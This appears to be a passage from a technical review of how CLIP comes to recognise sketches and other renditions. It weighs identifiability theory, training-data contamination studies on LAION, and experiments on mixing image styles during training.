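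The model can still label a sketch correctly when the text names a different style, as the usual description, "a photo of a dog", does. Suppose the word "photo" adds 0.5 in the style position of both texts. The sketch of the dog then scores 0.32 with "a photo of a dog" and −0.32 with "a photo of a cat". Both scores are lower than they were without "photo", but the dog description still scores higher.

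The last row of the table shows how this can fail. Here the sketch style also adds 1.2 in the cat position, perhaps because thin parallel lines resemble whiskers. The sketch still has its full dog component, but the label changes to "cat".

More generally, let an image embedding be the sum of a class part $c_y$ and a style part $s$, and let $w_y$ and $w_k$ be the text vectors, of length 1, for the correct class and a rival. The length of the image embedding divides both scores equally, so it drops out of the comparison, and the correct class wins if

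$$(w_y-w_k)\cdot c_y \;>\; (w_k-w_y)\cdot s$$

The left side is the class's lead over its rival, and the right side is how much more the style adds to the rival than to the class. In the example these are 1 and 1.2. A leak of 0.8 would not have changed the label, and neither would a leak of 1.2 into both the dog and cat positions. But if sketches also activated the dog feature more weakly than photographs, say at 0.3, a leak of 0.4 would flip the label. On ImageNet-Sketch each class has 999 rivals, so even if the mechanism is right, small leaks and weaker class features could account for the 16 points that CLIP loses between photographs and sketches.

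OpenAI researchers used writing instead of style to cause a similar error in a real CLIP model. One of the model's neurons responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". By activating the neuron with that string, they got the model to classify a dog as a piggy bank.

### Why matching captions might produce such features

The example assumes that the class has directions of its own. The usual argument is that training would produce them because matching pictures to captions rewards only what the two share, such as the dog but not the grain of the paper.

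Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, turned this argument into a theorem. They suppose that hidden factors generate each pair:

$$x_{\text{image}}=f_1(c,\,s,\,m_1),\qquad x_{\text{text}}=f_2(c,\,\tilde{s},\,m_2)$$

The factors $c$, called content, are identical for the image and its text. The factors $s$ may change between the image and the text, where they are written $\tilde{s}$. The factors $m_1$, such as the camera angle, belong only to the image, and the factors $m_2$, such as the choice of phrase, belong only to the text. Daunhawer and colleagues call $s$ "style", by which they mean any factor that the image and text don't reliably share, whether or not it relates to drawing or painting.

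In place of the usual contrastive loss they analyse a form that it approaches with very large batches:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_1(x_{\text{image}})-g_2(x_{\text{text}})\rVert-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(g_1(x_{\text{image}}))+H(g_2(x_{\text{text}}))\big]$$

Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the encoders. The first term pulls each image towards its own text, and the entropy terms $H$ spread the embeddings out so that they do not all collapse to one point. The theorem assumes that

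- $f_1$ and $f_2$ are smooth and invertible, so that the image and the text each fully determine the factors behind them;
- all factors are continuous, and every combination of them can occur;
- each factor in $s$ has some chance of changing between image and text;
- the embedding has exactly as many numbers as there are content factors;
- the encoders are smooth and reach the lowest possible loss.

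Under these assumptions, each encoder's output is an invertible function of $c$ alone, so the embedding keeps all of the content and nothing else. If captions never mentioned whether a picture is a drawing, the medium would belong to $m_1$, and a photograph and a sketch with the same content would have identical embeddings. The theorem therefore supports the style-invariant reading if captions never mention style.

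The theorem has several limits when applied to sketches. It guarantees recovery of the content only as a block, which the invertible function may scramble in any way, so the model need not have a dog neuron or a dog direction that a text vector could pick out. The theorem also excludes discrete categories such as "dog" and "cat". Because it describes the best encoders for the kinds of pairs that occur in training, it gives no guarantee for sketches if the training data contained none.

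Daunhawer and colleagues also trained encoders on computer-generated scenes. The texts always gave the object's shape and position but were unreliable about its colour, while rotation, background colour and the position of the spotlight affected only the image. The image embeddings captured shape and position well once they had three or four dimensions, and mostly left out the image-only factors at any size. With more dimensions, they also captured the object's colour. Daunhawer and colleagues conclude that, without a limit on capacity, contrastive learning can encode any shared factor, even an unreliable one. In a numerical simulation, they could also predict much of the style $s$ from the embedding when $s$ depended on the content. Something similar could happen with unicorns, which appear mostly in drawings, so the style can be guessed from the subject.

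The main later extension covers captions that omit or misstate attributes. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, prove that the best embeddings depend only on the attributes that captions include and do not alter. Their result allows any pattern of dependence among the attributes, but it is weaker in that it guarantees only local recovery. Small changes in a retained attribute change the embedding, but two widely separated states may share the same embedding. The result is also limited to the simplified loss, whose best solutions may differ from those of the loss that CLIP uses.

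The experiments fit the theorem fairly well. When captions of rendered objects gave only the shape, a classifier could recover little besides shape from the image embeddings. In a set of real photographs with independent attributes, captions that mentioned only colour produced embeddings with almost no information about the other attributes, even when the embedding had spare dimensions. Spare dimensions seem to help the model encode attributes that captions mention inconsistently, but not those they never mention.

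### When captions name the style

Many captions name the style, which complicates the argument. In the theorem by Daunhawer and colleagues, a factor that never differs between an image and its text counts as content. If every drawing came with the words "pencil sketch", the best encoder would have to keep the medium as well as the dog.

A batch of two pictures shows why. One is a photograph of a dog captioned "photo of a dog", and the other is a sketch captioned "sketch of a dog". A style-invariant model gives both pictures the same embedding, so it cannot match each picture to its own caption. Its average loss in choosing captions for the two pictures cannot fall below log 2, about 0.69. Style-separable vectors avoid this limit. If the captions have class and style parts like those of the images in the worked example, the sketch of the dog has a similarity of 1 to its own caption, 0.5 to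 "sketch of a cat", 0 to "photo of a dog" and −0.5 to "photo of a cat".

Real captions name the style only some of the time, and neither theorem covers that case directly. *SmartCLIP* (2025) gives conditions for recovering the hidden factors when captions describe only part of a picture, but uses them to develop a different training method, with adaptive masking. How often captions name a style that is present is also unclear. Cai and colleagues counted mentions of 146 concepts in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. The average colour appeared in 2.16 per cent of captions and the average post-processing term, such as "sepia", in 0.0118 per cent. They did not count "sketch", "cartoon" or "painting", and a share of all captions does not show how often the caption of a sepia photograph mentions sepia. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found some direct evidence that the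 wording matters. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, captions naming the style kept one kind of drawing separate from other images.

A model that retains information about an image's style does not necessarily represent it separately from the class. *Domain Adaptation via Prompt Learning* (2022) argues that training will separate the two, because it has to push a picture of a dog away both from captions with the right class and the wrong style and from captions with the right style and the wrong class. This seems too strong, because a model could match every caption perfectly by giving each combination of class and style its own unrelated vector. It would then have learned nothing that helps with a combination that was not in its training data.

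Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, give a more exact condition, for models that train on images alone. These models learn to match two altered copies of the same picture. Because a tight crop or a loss of colour can make one kind of picture look like another, the alterations create links between kinds. In their smallest example there are four pictures. Let $\rho$ be the strength of the link between pictures of the same class and style, $\alpha$ between those that differ only in style, $\beta$ between those that differ only in class, and $\gamma$ between those that differ in both. Training with three features then keeps the three strongest of these patterns:

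| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | $\rho+\alpha+\beta+\gamma$ |
| Style | + | + | − | − | $\rho-\alpha+\beta-\gamma$ |
| Class | + | − | + | − | $\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma$ |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | $\rho-\alpha-\beta+\gamma$ |

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both larger than $\gamma$, the mixed pattern is the weakest and drops out. Class and style then have separate directions, and a classifier trained to tell clocks from butterflies using only sketches also labels the photographs correctly. If $\gamma$ is larger than $\alpha$ but smaller than $\beta$, the class pattern drops out instead, and a classifier trained the same way gets every photograph wrong.

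Shen and colleagues found the favourable arrangement in features trained this way on DomainNet. The class and style directions were nearly at right angles, and classifiers told two styles apart with about 8 per cent error. The error was 14 per cent with a rival method that trains the network to hide the style. The two methods were about equally accurate on a style they had no labels for, at 44.9 and 45.8 per cent, so hiding the style brought little benefit.

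They did not prove this for captions, but a similar condition plausibly holds for them. A photograph and a sketch of a dog are linked if "my dog" could caption either, and photographs of a dog and a cat are linked by "photo of my pet". Fewer captions would suit both a sketch of a dog and a photograph of a cat.

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what embeddings must look like if a model handles new combinations. They consider concepts with two values each, a fixed image encoder and a linear classifier trained by gradient descent. In the dog and cat example, the classifier might be trained on photographs of both animals and sketches of cats, but no sketches of dogs. If it labels all four combinations correctly, and its probabilities would be the same whichever permitted set of three it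 had learned from, then every embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the step from cat to dog must be at right angles to the step from photograph to sketch. Embeddings of this form are also sufficient for the classifier to behave this way. The worked example satisfies both conditions on the embeddings until the leak tilts the style step towards "cat". Real models, including CLIP, fit this pattern only in part. Requiring identical probabilities is very strict, and without that requirement a model could still label correctly with a small tilt, as with the leak of 0.8.

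### Observations that would refute each reading

A model with no shared class features could also label sketches correctly, so correct labels cannot confirm either reading. For example, photographs of dogs might activate one feature and sketches of dogs another, with the text "dog" pointing halfway between the two. Each picture would then have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to "dog" and 0 to "cat", as in the style-separable example. The table compares the possible arrangements.

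| Arrangement | Similarity of dog photograph and dog sketch | Can a linear classifier read the style? | Does the text label the dog sketch correctly? | Does a dog–cat classifier fitted to photographs work on dog sketches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style-invariant | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Style-separable | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Leak into "cat" | 0 | yes | no | no |
| Separate features for each style | 0 | yes | yes | no better than chance |

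If a linear classifier could reliably identify the style from CLIP's embeddings, strict invariance would be false. The looser claim, that a dog's embeddings are nearly the same in every style, allows for a faint trace of style. It would be false if the embeddings of dog photographs were usually closer to those of cat photographs than to those of dog sketches, but that finding would not count against the style-separable reading.

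One could try to refute the style-separable reading by fitting a classifier to photographs and testing it on sketches, the test Bernardi and colleagues use to define abstraction. If it failed but a second classifier fitted to sketches succeeded, the embeddings would encode a sketch's class in different directions from a photograph's. If both classifiers failed, the sketch's class would be missing from the embeddings or hard to read from them, which would count against both readings.

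CLIP has passed a version of this test. The classifier that Radford and colleagues fitted to ImageNet's photographs still labelled about 57 per cent of the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch correctly, so photographs and sketches must share some class features. These features could describe outline rather than meaning, since the vectors in the example would work equally well if the first number stood for "dog-shaped". The result also doesn't show how the features came to be shared. Every argument from captions assumes that the training data included some sketches.

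## The case that the training data already held sketches

If CLIP trained on millions of sketches, its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch may need no special explanation, because any classifier does well on the kind of picture it trained on. The ResNet-101 does badly on sketches because ImageNet's makers kept drawings out, whereas CLIP learned from pictures on the web, where cartoons, clip art and colouring pages are common. On this view, the 35-point gap between the two models on ImageNet-Sketch reflects their training data, and a model trained on sketches is not generalising when it labels a new one.

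If CLIP recognises sketches because its training data included them, it could use one dog feature for both photographs and sketches or a separate feature for each. Either could give the right label, so CLIP's scores alone would no longer be a reason to infer abstraction.

Training data can contaminate the test in two ways. It may contain the test images themselves or very similar pictures, which researchers call sample contamination. It may also contain other pictures in the same style, whatever their subject, which is called domain contamination. The first large experiment on the question dealt with sample contamination but left most of the domain contamination in place.

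### Removing the closest matches

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so researchers have used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. It is a reasonable substitute because a ViT-B/32, one of the smaller vision transformers, scores 49.4 per cent on ImageNet-Sketch when trained on it, compared with 42.3 per cent for OpenAI's own version.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M for images that resemble the test images. They measured resemblance as the cosine similarity between the images' embeddings in a separate CLIP model. By this measure, 1,553 images in ImageNet-Sketch (3.1 per cent) had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, while only 18 had one among ImageNet's training photographs. CLIP also did better on sketches that resembled images in its training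 data. It labelled 35 per cent of sketches correctly when the closest training image had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69 per cent when there was a duplicate.

The correlation does not prove that similar training images caused the higher accuracy, because a typical drawing of a common object is both easier to recognise and more likely to have similar images on the web. The researchers therefore trained new models after removing images from LAION-200M, a version of the collection without duplicates. CLIP trained on this version is nearly as accurate as CLIP trained on the full collection. When they discarded the half that least resembled ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy on the sketches rose slightly, from 48.6 to 50.2 per cent. Discarding the most similar images lowered accuracy far more than discarding the same number at random.

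Cuts of this size take away much besides sketches, so the main experiment was narrower. Its aim was to leave LAION no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. For each test image $t$, the researchers deleted every LAION image $x$ for which

$$s(t,x) \;>\; \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

where $s$ is the similarity and $z$ runs over ImageNet's training images. Suppose that $t$ is a sketch of a terrier and that its closest match in ImageNet has a similarity of 0.6 (an invented figure). The rule then deletes any copy of the sketch from LAION, along with every other picture above 0.6, most of which will be drawings of dogs. A drawing of a teapot at 0.4 stays, unless it lies too close to some other test image.

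The rule deleted 8.3 million images for ImageNet-Sketch, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 48.6 to 43.2 per cent, a relative drop of 11 per cent. It deleted 5.7 million images for ImageNet-R, and accuracy fell from 72.6 to 68.3 per cent, a relative drop of 6 per cent. Pruning against six test sets at once lowered the two scores to 42.0 and 67.3 per cent.

In another version, the researchers added ImageNet's training photographs to LAION before pruning it against ImageNet-Sketch. The resulting model scored 68.3 per cent on ImageNet and 44.8 per cent on ImageNet-Sketch. A classifier trained only on ImageNet with the same ImageNet score should get about 14 per cent on ImageNet-Sketch. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches contribute to CLIP's accuracy but are not the main cause, and that a large and diverse dataset lets CLIP learn more general features.

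The method relies on one CLIP model to identify which images resemble each other, and the researchers could not guarantee that it found every close match. But a larger CLIP model gave similar results, and the two models' scores for how close each sketch comes to ImageNet had a correlation of 0.87.

### The renditions that pruning left behind

The pruning rule depends on what a picture shows as well as on its style. It deletes drawings that resemble a particular test image and leaves most other drawings in the dataset. The 2023 paper acknowledges that sketches of other animals and objects remained, and that removing them all would have required a classifier that could tell a sketch from a photograph. After pruning against ImageNet-Sketch, about 8.9 million LAION images were still within 10 per cent of the similarity cut-off for deletion, compared with 131,000 images in ImageNet.

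A year later, much the same group built the missing classifier (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They applied it to the images left after the earlier study pruned its data against all six test sets. At least 6.4 per cent of these images, about 12 million, were renditions. By the same strict count, LAION-200M had held nearly 16 million before pruning, so the rule had removed only about a quarter. With a less strict setting of the classifier, the number left is about 22 million. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images include about 5,000 renditions by the strict count.

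The pruned model had therefore trained on over two thousand times as many renditions as an ImageNet classifier. Its 30-point advantage on sketches could come from those 12 million images, and the pruning study cannot rule this out.

### Sorting LAION into photographs and renditions

To test domain contamination directly, Mayilvahanan and colleagues had to train CLIP on data without renditions, which meant sorting the 200 million images in LAION-200M. One of them first labelled a random sample of 19,000 by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and about a quarter were renditions. Two other team members relabelled 3,000 of these images, and the majority label matched the original for 93 per cent.

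The labels depend on texture. A picture that preserves fine-grained texture counts as natural, and one with flat or simplified texture counts as a rendition. Under this rule, high-quality computer renderings are natural, and so are objects with a common logo and street signs with a walking figure. A tattoo on a clearly visible hand or back is ambiguous, as is a sculpture with real objects around it.

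The team then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images, starting from an existing CLIP model. They chose one classifier to pick out natural images and another to pick out renditions, and set each one's confidence threshold so that 98 per cent of its choices in a validation set were correct. At these thresholds, each classifier accepted fewer than half of the held-out images it should have accepted, and nearly 64 per cent of LAION-200M ended up in neither group. The remaining images formed two datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million.

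They also had to clean the test sets. By the texture rule, 101 of 1,000 hand-checked images from DomainNet's paintings were natural, as were 49 of 1,000 from ImageNet-Sketch. A model trained on photographs can label such images without generalising to a new style. The team used the classifiers again to cut ImageNet-Sketch to 34,564 images and ImageNet-R to 15,847.

### Training on photographs alone

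Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a series of ViT-B/32 CLIP models from scratch. One used only LAION-Natural. For two others, they replaced some of its images with renditions, 13 million for one model and 16 million for the other, keeping the total at 57 million. A fourth used a random sample of 57 million images from LAION-200M. The table gives each model's average accuracy, in per cent, on the cleaned versions of five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet's five styles other than photographs).

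| Training data (57 million images) | Clear renditions among them | Photograph tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | almost none | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced | 13 million | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced | 16 million | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 4.5 to 7.9 million (estimate) | 37.0 | 39.6 |

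Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. The photo-only model is therefore not worse in general. The random sample did nearly as well as the mixture with 13 million renditions, even though it had at most about half as many clear ones, possibly because it also contained many ambiguous images, some of which combine drawn and photographed elements. The team expects such images to help considerably but did not test this.

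They repeated the comparison at five dataset sizes, from 4 million to 57 million images. Each time, they divided the accuracy of a photo-only model by that of a model trained on an equally large random sample. The ratio was about 0.4 on most of the cleaned rendition tests and about 1 or higher on the photograph tests, and it hardly changed with size. Both kinds of model improved with more data, but the photo-only model did not catch up on the rendition tests even with fourteen times as many photographs.

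Applying this ratio to the scores that made CLIP famous would lower the best 2021 model from 60.2 per cent to about 24 on ImageNet-Sketch, and from 88.9 per cent to about 36 on ImageNet-R. The ResNet-101 scores 25.2 and 37.7. The calculation is rough, because the 2021 model is larger and was trained on different data, but it is consistent with the team's conclusion that CLIP trained without renditions generalises to them about as well as models trained on ImageNet.

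Measurements of effective robustness support the same conclusion. The models trained on LAION-Natural came much closer to the line for ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R than the other CLIP models did. They kept CLIP's full advantage on unusual photographs, such as those in ObjectNet, so domain contamination with renditions explains only part of CLIP's robustness. To check the ImageNet line, the team also trained ResNets on ImageNet with and without its few renditions, and found no significant difference. These results refine the finding of "Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)", which traced CLIP's robustness to its training data without identifying the property responsible.

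### How many renditions a model needs

The team also looked for the best mixture of photographs and renditions at a fixed total size. According to the paper's main text, models did best across both kinds of test with one to three photographs per rendition, though a figure caption reverses the ratio. On either reading, LAION-200M has fewer renditions than the best mixture, with about one for every four photographs.

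In a further experiment, the researchers kept the set of photographs fixed and added renditions. Adding a small number of renditions raised accuracy on the rendition tests more than adding a much larger number of photographs did. But the more photographs a model had trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy.

That is hard to reconcile with the crudest version of the contamination account, in which a model learns drawings as a separate subject. If the model learned nothing about drawn dogs from photographs of dogs, extra photographs would not reduce the number of drawings it needs. The photographs could be improving a feature for dogs that also applies to drawings, or something simpler, such as edge detection or the text encoder.

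The photo-only model's 17.8 per cent is also well above the average of about 0.3 per cent expected from random guessing on the seven rendition tests, which have between 200 and 991 classes each. Some of what the model learned from photographs therefore carries over to renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' statement that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalisation to new domains is too strong if it means that photographs teach a model nothing about drawings. But classifiers trained on ImageNet also score far above chance on sketches, so the photo-only model's result is no reason to credit image-text models with a special ability.

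### Doubts about the photo-only score

The 17.8 per cent may be too high as a measure of what photographs alone can teach, because LAION-Natural probably contains some renditions. On held-out images, 95 per cent, not 98, of those the classifier accepted as natural were natural. At that rate, nearly 3 million of the 57 million images would be renditions or ambiguous. The true number is probably lower, because photographs are more common in LAION than in the held-out set, where each category made up a third. But even a few renditions have a large effect on what a model learns, and the labelling rule allows logos and walking figures, which are also flat drawings.

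Other features of the experiment may have made the score too low. The labelling rule treats a blurry, grainy or low-resolution photograph as a rendition if it has lost much of its texture, so the classifier probably excluded some photographs along with the drawings, including those most likely to teach a model to recognise things without texture. The photo-only model was therefore trained on few images with little texture. Most of the excluded ones were drawings but some were photographs, so we cannot tell whether the lack of drawings in particular lowered the model's score.

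The team also did not match the objects in LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition. DomainNet's categories include dragons and mermaids, which have few photographs, so the photo-only model may have had little chance to learn them in any style. The scores are also zero-shot, so part of the drop in scores may come from a text encoder that was trained on few captions of drawings.

The effect of scale is harder to judge. LAION-Natural is a seventh the size of the dataset OpenAI used in 2021, and the ViT-B/32 is much smaller than the best CLIP model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold for larger datasets because the ratio stayed level from 4 to 57 million images. That argument is reasonable for a dataset of 400 million images but weaker for much larger models trained on billions of photographs, because such models might learn enough about outlines to narrow the gap.

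### Tests with other data and other methods

Kempf and colleagues found a gap of similar size in a smaller experiment with different data. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on captioned photographs from ImageNet and on DomainNet's photographs. These models correctly labelled 19.5 per cent of DomainNet's sketches in the classes that the researchers had set aside for testing. Models that had also trained on other styles and on sketches of the tested classes scored 44.3 per cent. The ratio of the first score to the second is 0.44, compared with 0.45 for LAION-Natural and the random sample in the 2024 study.

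This experiment also resolves the concern about unmatched objects, because the photo-only models had seen photographs of every class in the test. Kempf and colleagues obtained consistent results with two other collections of captioned images, two other image encoders and the SigLIP loss. They interpret the pruning study differently, as possible evidence that CLIP can combine a familiar class with a familiar style. However, they agree that a model needs more than photographs.

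Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to remove the contamination from an already trained model instead of training a new one. They attached a small classifier that learned to tell DomainNet's images from random noise, and adjusted CLIP's image encoder to prevent the classifier from doing so. At the same time, they trained the model on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9 to 45.5 per cent, but on ImageNet-Sketch it fell only from 32.3 to 30.7 per cent, and training on the captioned images alone accounted for half of that smaller drop.

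If the procedure had erased what the model learned about sketches, accuracy should have fallen on both sets. Accuracy on DomainNet's photographs also fell, by seven points, so the procedure seems to have made the model worse on DomainNet in particular, not on sketches in general. Son and colleagues call their method an approximation, and its results are much weaker evidence than results from a model trained without renditions.

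They present a second result as consistent with domain contamination. After fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, they tested it on 33 datasets. Accuracy was lower on datasets that differed more from ImageNet, with a correlation of −0.76. However, their measure of difference averaged two scores, one for unfamiliar images and one for unfamiliar class names. The image score alone correlated with accuracy at only −0.10, so this result provides little evidence about style.

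*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) partly answers the similarity argument. The study took CLIP models fine-tuned by other researchers' methods on labelled images from several domains, and tested them on a domain left out of the fine-tuning. A test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M predicted accuracy only weakly, while its similarity to the text of its correct class, measured before fine-tuning, predicted accuracy much better. Accuracy was close to zero for images with the lowest similarity to their class text and nearly perfect for those with the highest.

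Teterwak and colleagues infer that having similar images in the training data is not enough, and that the model must also have learned them well. This qualifies the correlation in the pruning study, but it is not evidence against domain contamination. Zero-shot classification already relies on the similarity between an image and its class text, so the finding mostly means that fine-tuning seldom helps with images that CLIP already handled badly. Teterwak and colleagues make no claim about where a high similarity comes from, and training on sketches is one obvious source.

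There is better evidence that models trained on web images can cope with something new, though it concerns distorted photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), two of whom had worked on the 2024 study of renditions, accept that web-scale datasets already contain the blur and noise used in older robustness tests. They designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. They had 58 models and 19 people sort the distorted images into 16 categories. The best models roughly matched the best person on three distortions and did far better on the other three.

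The distortion most like a drawing breaks the photograph into bent vertical strokes but keeps its colours. At the strongest setting, people did better than every model. Li and colleagues also tested a large model trained on two billion LAION images and then on ImageNet. It labelled 99.8 per cent of undistorted photographs correctly, but only 51 per cent of the stroke images, averaged over all settings. After further training on images with the six distortions, it labelled 94 per cent of the stroke images correctly.

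## The case that mixed training styles build shared features

A model that does badly on sketches after training only on photographs might improve without training on any sketches. Clip art, paintings and cartoons also depict things without their natural colour and texture. If training rewards a model for matching penguins in all these styles to the word "penguin", it may learn penguin features that also work for pencil sketches. On this view, CLIP recognises sketches because its training images came in many styles, and what it learned from one style carries over to others.

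Features could carry over to a style that was absent from training (domain generalisation) or to a new pairing of a familiar class with a familiar style (compositional generalisation). Compositional generalisation is probably more relevant for a model trained on web data, which includes almost every common style but may lack some pairings, such as a tattoo of a radiator.

This view is compatible with abstraction, which requires features that respond to the same object, such as a penguin, in several styles. It predicts that training on clip art and paintings should improve accuracy on sketches, unlike the crudest contamination account, in which a model learns each style separately. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found a similar benefit from variety in image generators. With the total number of training images fixed, covering more combinations of colour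 and shape helped more than including more images of each one.

### Four training mixtures

Kempf and colleagues tested the prediction for CLIP by controlling which styles and classes the model trained on. They set aside 15 of DomainNet's 345 classes for testing, including banana, lion, penguin, saxophone and traffic light. They picked these partly at random, taking no more than one from each broad category, such as mammals or tools. When sketches are the test style, the model is shown sketches of these 15 classes and chooses among all 345 class names, so random guessing would be right about 0.3 per cent of the time.

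Every mixture contains photographs of all the classes. In the main experiments these come from DomainNet and from ImageNet-Captions, a set of ImageNet photographs with captions made from their titles, tags and descriptions. With sketches as the test style, the four mixtures are

- photographs only;
- photographs and DomainNet's four other styles (clip art, infographics, paintings and QuickDraw), with all 345 classes in each;
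- photographs and sketches of the 330 classes outside the test;
- photographs, the four other styles and sketches of those 330 classes.

The second mixture tests domain generalisation, and the last two test compositional generalisation, one with little variety and the other with a lot. Kempf and colleagues removed some images to make these three mixtures the same size. The photo-only set was slightly smaller.

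DomainNet has no captions, so the researchers generated them from templates such as "a sketch of a penguin". About half the captions named the style, and the rest used a neutral word such as "image" or "picture". The researchers then trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder from scratch, repeating each run with three random seeds. For comparison, they trained ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers on the same kinds of mixture, using class labels in place of captions.

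### Accuracy on sketches

The table gives the percentage accuracy on sketches of the 15 test classes. It includes three further mixtures, one with sketches of the test classes and two with sketches of classes outside the 345 options.

| Training images | CLIP | Classifier without captions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 | 15.0 |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 | 27.4 |
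| Photographs and sketches of the other 330 classes | 19.2 | 12.0 |
| Photographs, four other styles and sketches of the other 330 classes | 28.1 | 22.2 |
| Photographs and sketches of classes outside the 345 | 27.1 | – |
| Photographs, four other styles and sketches of classes outside the 345 | 36.9 | 30.1 |
| All styles, including sketches of the test classes | 44.3 | – |

Adding the four other styles raised CLIP's accuracy from 19.5 to 30.1 per cent without any of DomainNet's sketches. The model reached 44.3 per cent when it had trained on sketches of the test classes, so the other styles closed 43 per cent of the gap. If the model had learned each style separately, clip art and paintings would not have helped.

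However, sketches were not entirely new to this model, because QuickDraw images are also line drawings. An experiment in the paper shows how much such overlaps matter. Kempf and colleagues used clip art as the test style and added the other styles to the training mixture one at a time. At first, sketches and QuickDraw helped most. Once sketches were in the mixture, paintings and infographics helped more than QuickDraw. The researchers suspect that sketches and QuickDraw teach similar features, since both mostly show outlines in black, white and grey. Some additions slightly lowered accuracy. An extra style therefore seems to help when it shares something with the test style that the rest of the mixture lacks.

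The researchers tested how many sketches of the test classes a model needs to reach 44.3 per cent accuracy. They started from the mixture that scored 28.1 per cent and added 5 to 80 per cent of the available sketches of those classes. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number added and reached 44.3 per cent only with the full set. If the model already had a general penguin feature that lacked only a link to sketches, one would expect the first few sketches to help much more than the later ones.

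### Why sketches of other classes can hurt

Training on sketches of some classes, such as dogs and tractors, gave CLIP no clear benefit in labelling sketches of others, such as penguins, although one would expect it to. Adding sketches of the other 330 classes left CLIP's accuracy at about the photo-only level (19.2 per cent). With four other styles in the mixture, adding the sketches lowered accuracy from 30.1 to 28.1 per cent. This drop is a less firm result than the lack of a clear benefit, because it is small and not consistent. With the SigLIP loss, for example, accuracy rose from 26.1 to 27.5 per cent. The sketches clearly harmed the classifiers, whose accuracy fell from 27.4 to 22.2 per cent.

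Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learns the shortcut that a sketch always belongs to one of the classes it saw as sketches in training. An invented example shows how this could happen. Each vector has three numbers, for "penguin", "dog" and style (+1 for a photograph, −1 for a sketch). Suppose a sketch of a penguin has the embedding (0.5, 0, −1), where the 0.5 is a weak penguin feature. The word "penguin" only accompanied photographs in training, so its text vector has moved towards them and is (1, 0, 0.6). "Dog" accompanied both photographs and sketches, so its text vector is (0, 1, 0). The penguin sketch then has a cosine similarity of −0.08 to "penguin" and 0 to "dog", so the model labels it a dog. If the training data had contained no sketches of dogs either, the vector for "dog" would be (0, 1, 0.6), its similarity to the sketch would be −0.46, and the model would label the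 sketch a penguin.

To test the idea, the researchers replaced the sketches of the 330 classes with sketches from ImageNet-Sketch, leaving out every ImageNet class that matches one in DomainNet. The model still trained on sketches, but these no longer gave any of the 345 options an advantage. Accuracy rose from 19.2 to 27.1 per cent with photographs as the only other style, and from 28.1 to 36.9 per cent with all the other styles. Without training on any sketches of the test classes, the best of these models closed 70 per cent of the gap between 19.5 and 44.3 per cent.

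The replacement also changed the number of classes, because about 550 ImageNet classes have no match in DomainNet. The researchers therefore ran another series that kept all of these unmatched classes and added sketches from varying numbers of the original 330 classes. With two exceptions, accuracy improved steadily as the number of original classes fell, which supports the shortcut explanation. Adding more classes from outside the list reduced the harm but did not remove it.

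The score of 36.9 per cent is the best evidence that features can carry over to a new pairing of class and style, but it comes from favourable conditions. A web-trained model has usually trained on drawings of many of the test classes but on few or no drawings of others. This is closer to the mixture that produced the score of 28.1 per cent. In the example above, the image encoder detects the penguin, and the error comes from comparing the image with the text vectors. If the same happens in the trained models, the lower scores understate how much the image features have in common across styles.

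### Another reading of the pruning study

These results led Kempf and colleagues to reinterpret the pruning study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in which CLIP kept 89 per cent of its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch after the closest matches were removed from its training data. They compare the unpruned dataset to the mixture that includes sketches of the test classes, and the pruned one to the mixture with sketches of other classes only. The second mixture's score of 36.9 is 83 per cent of the first's 44.3, which is roughly comparable to the 89 per cent in the pruning study. On this reading, the pruned model labelled sketches of terriers by combining what it had learned about terriers with what it had learned about drawings of other things.

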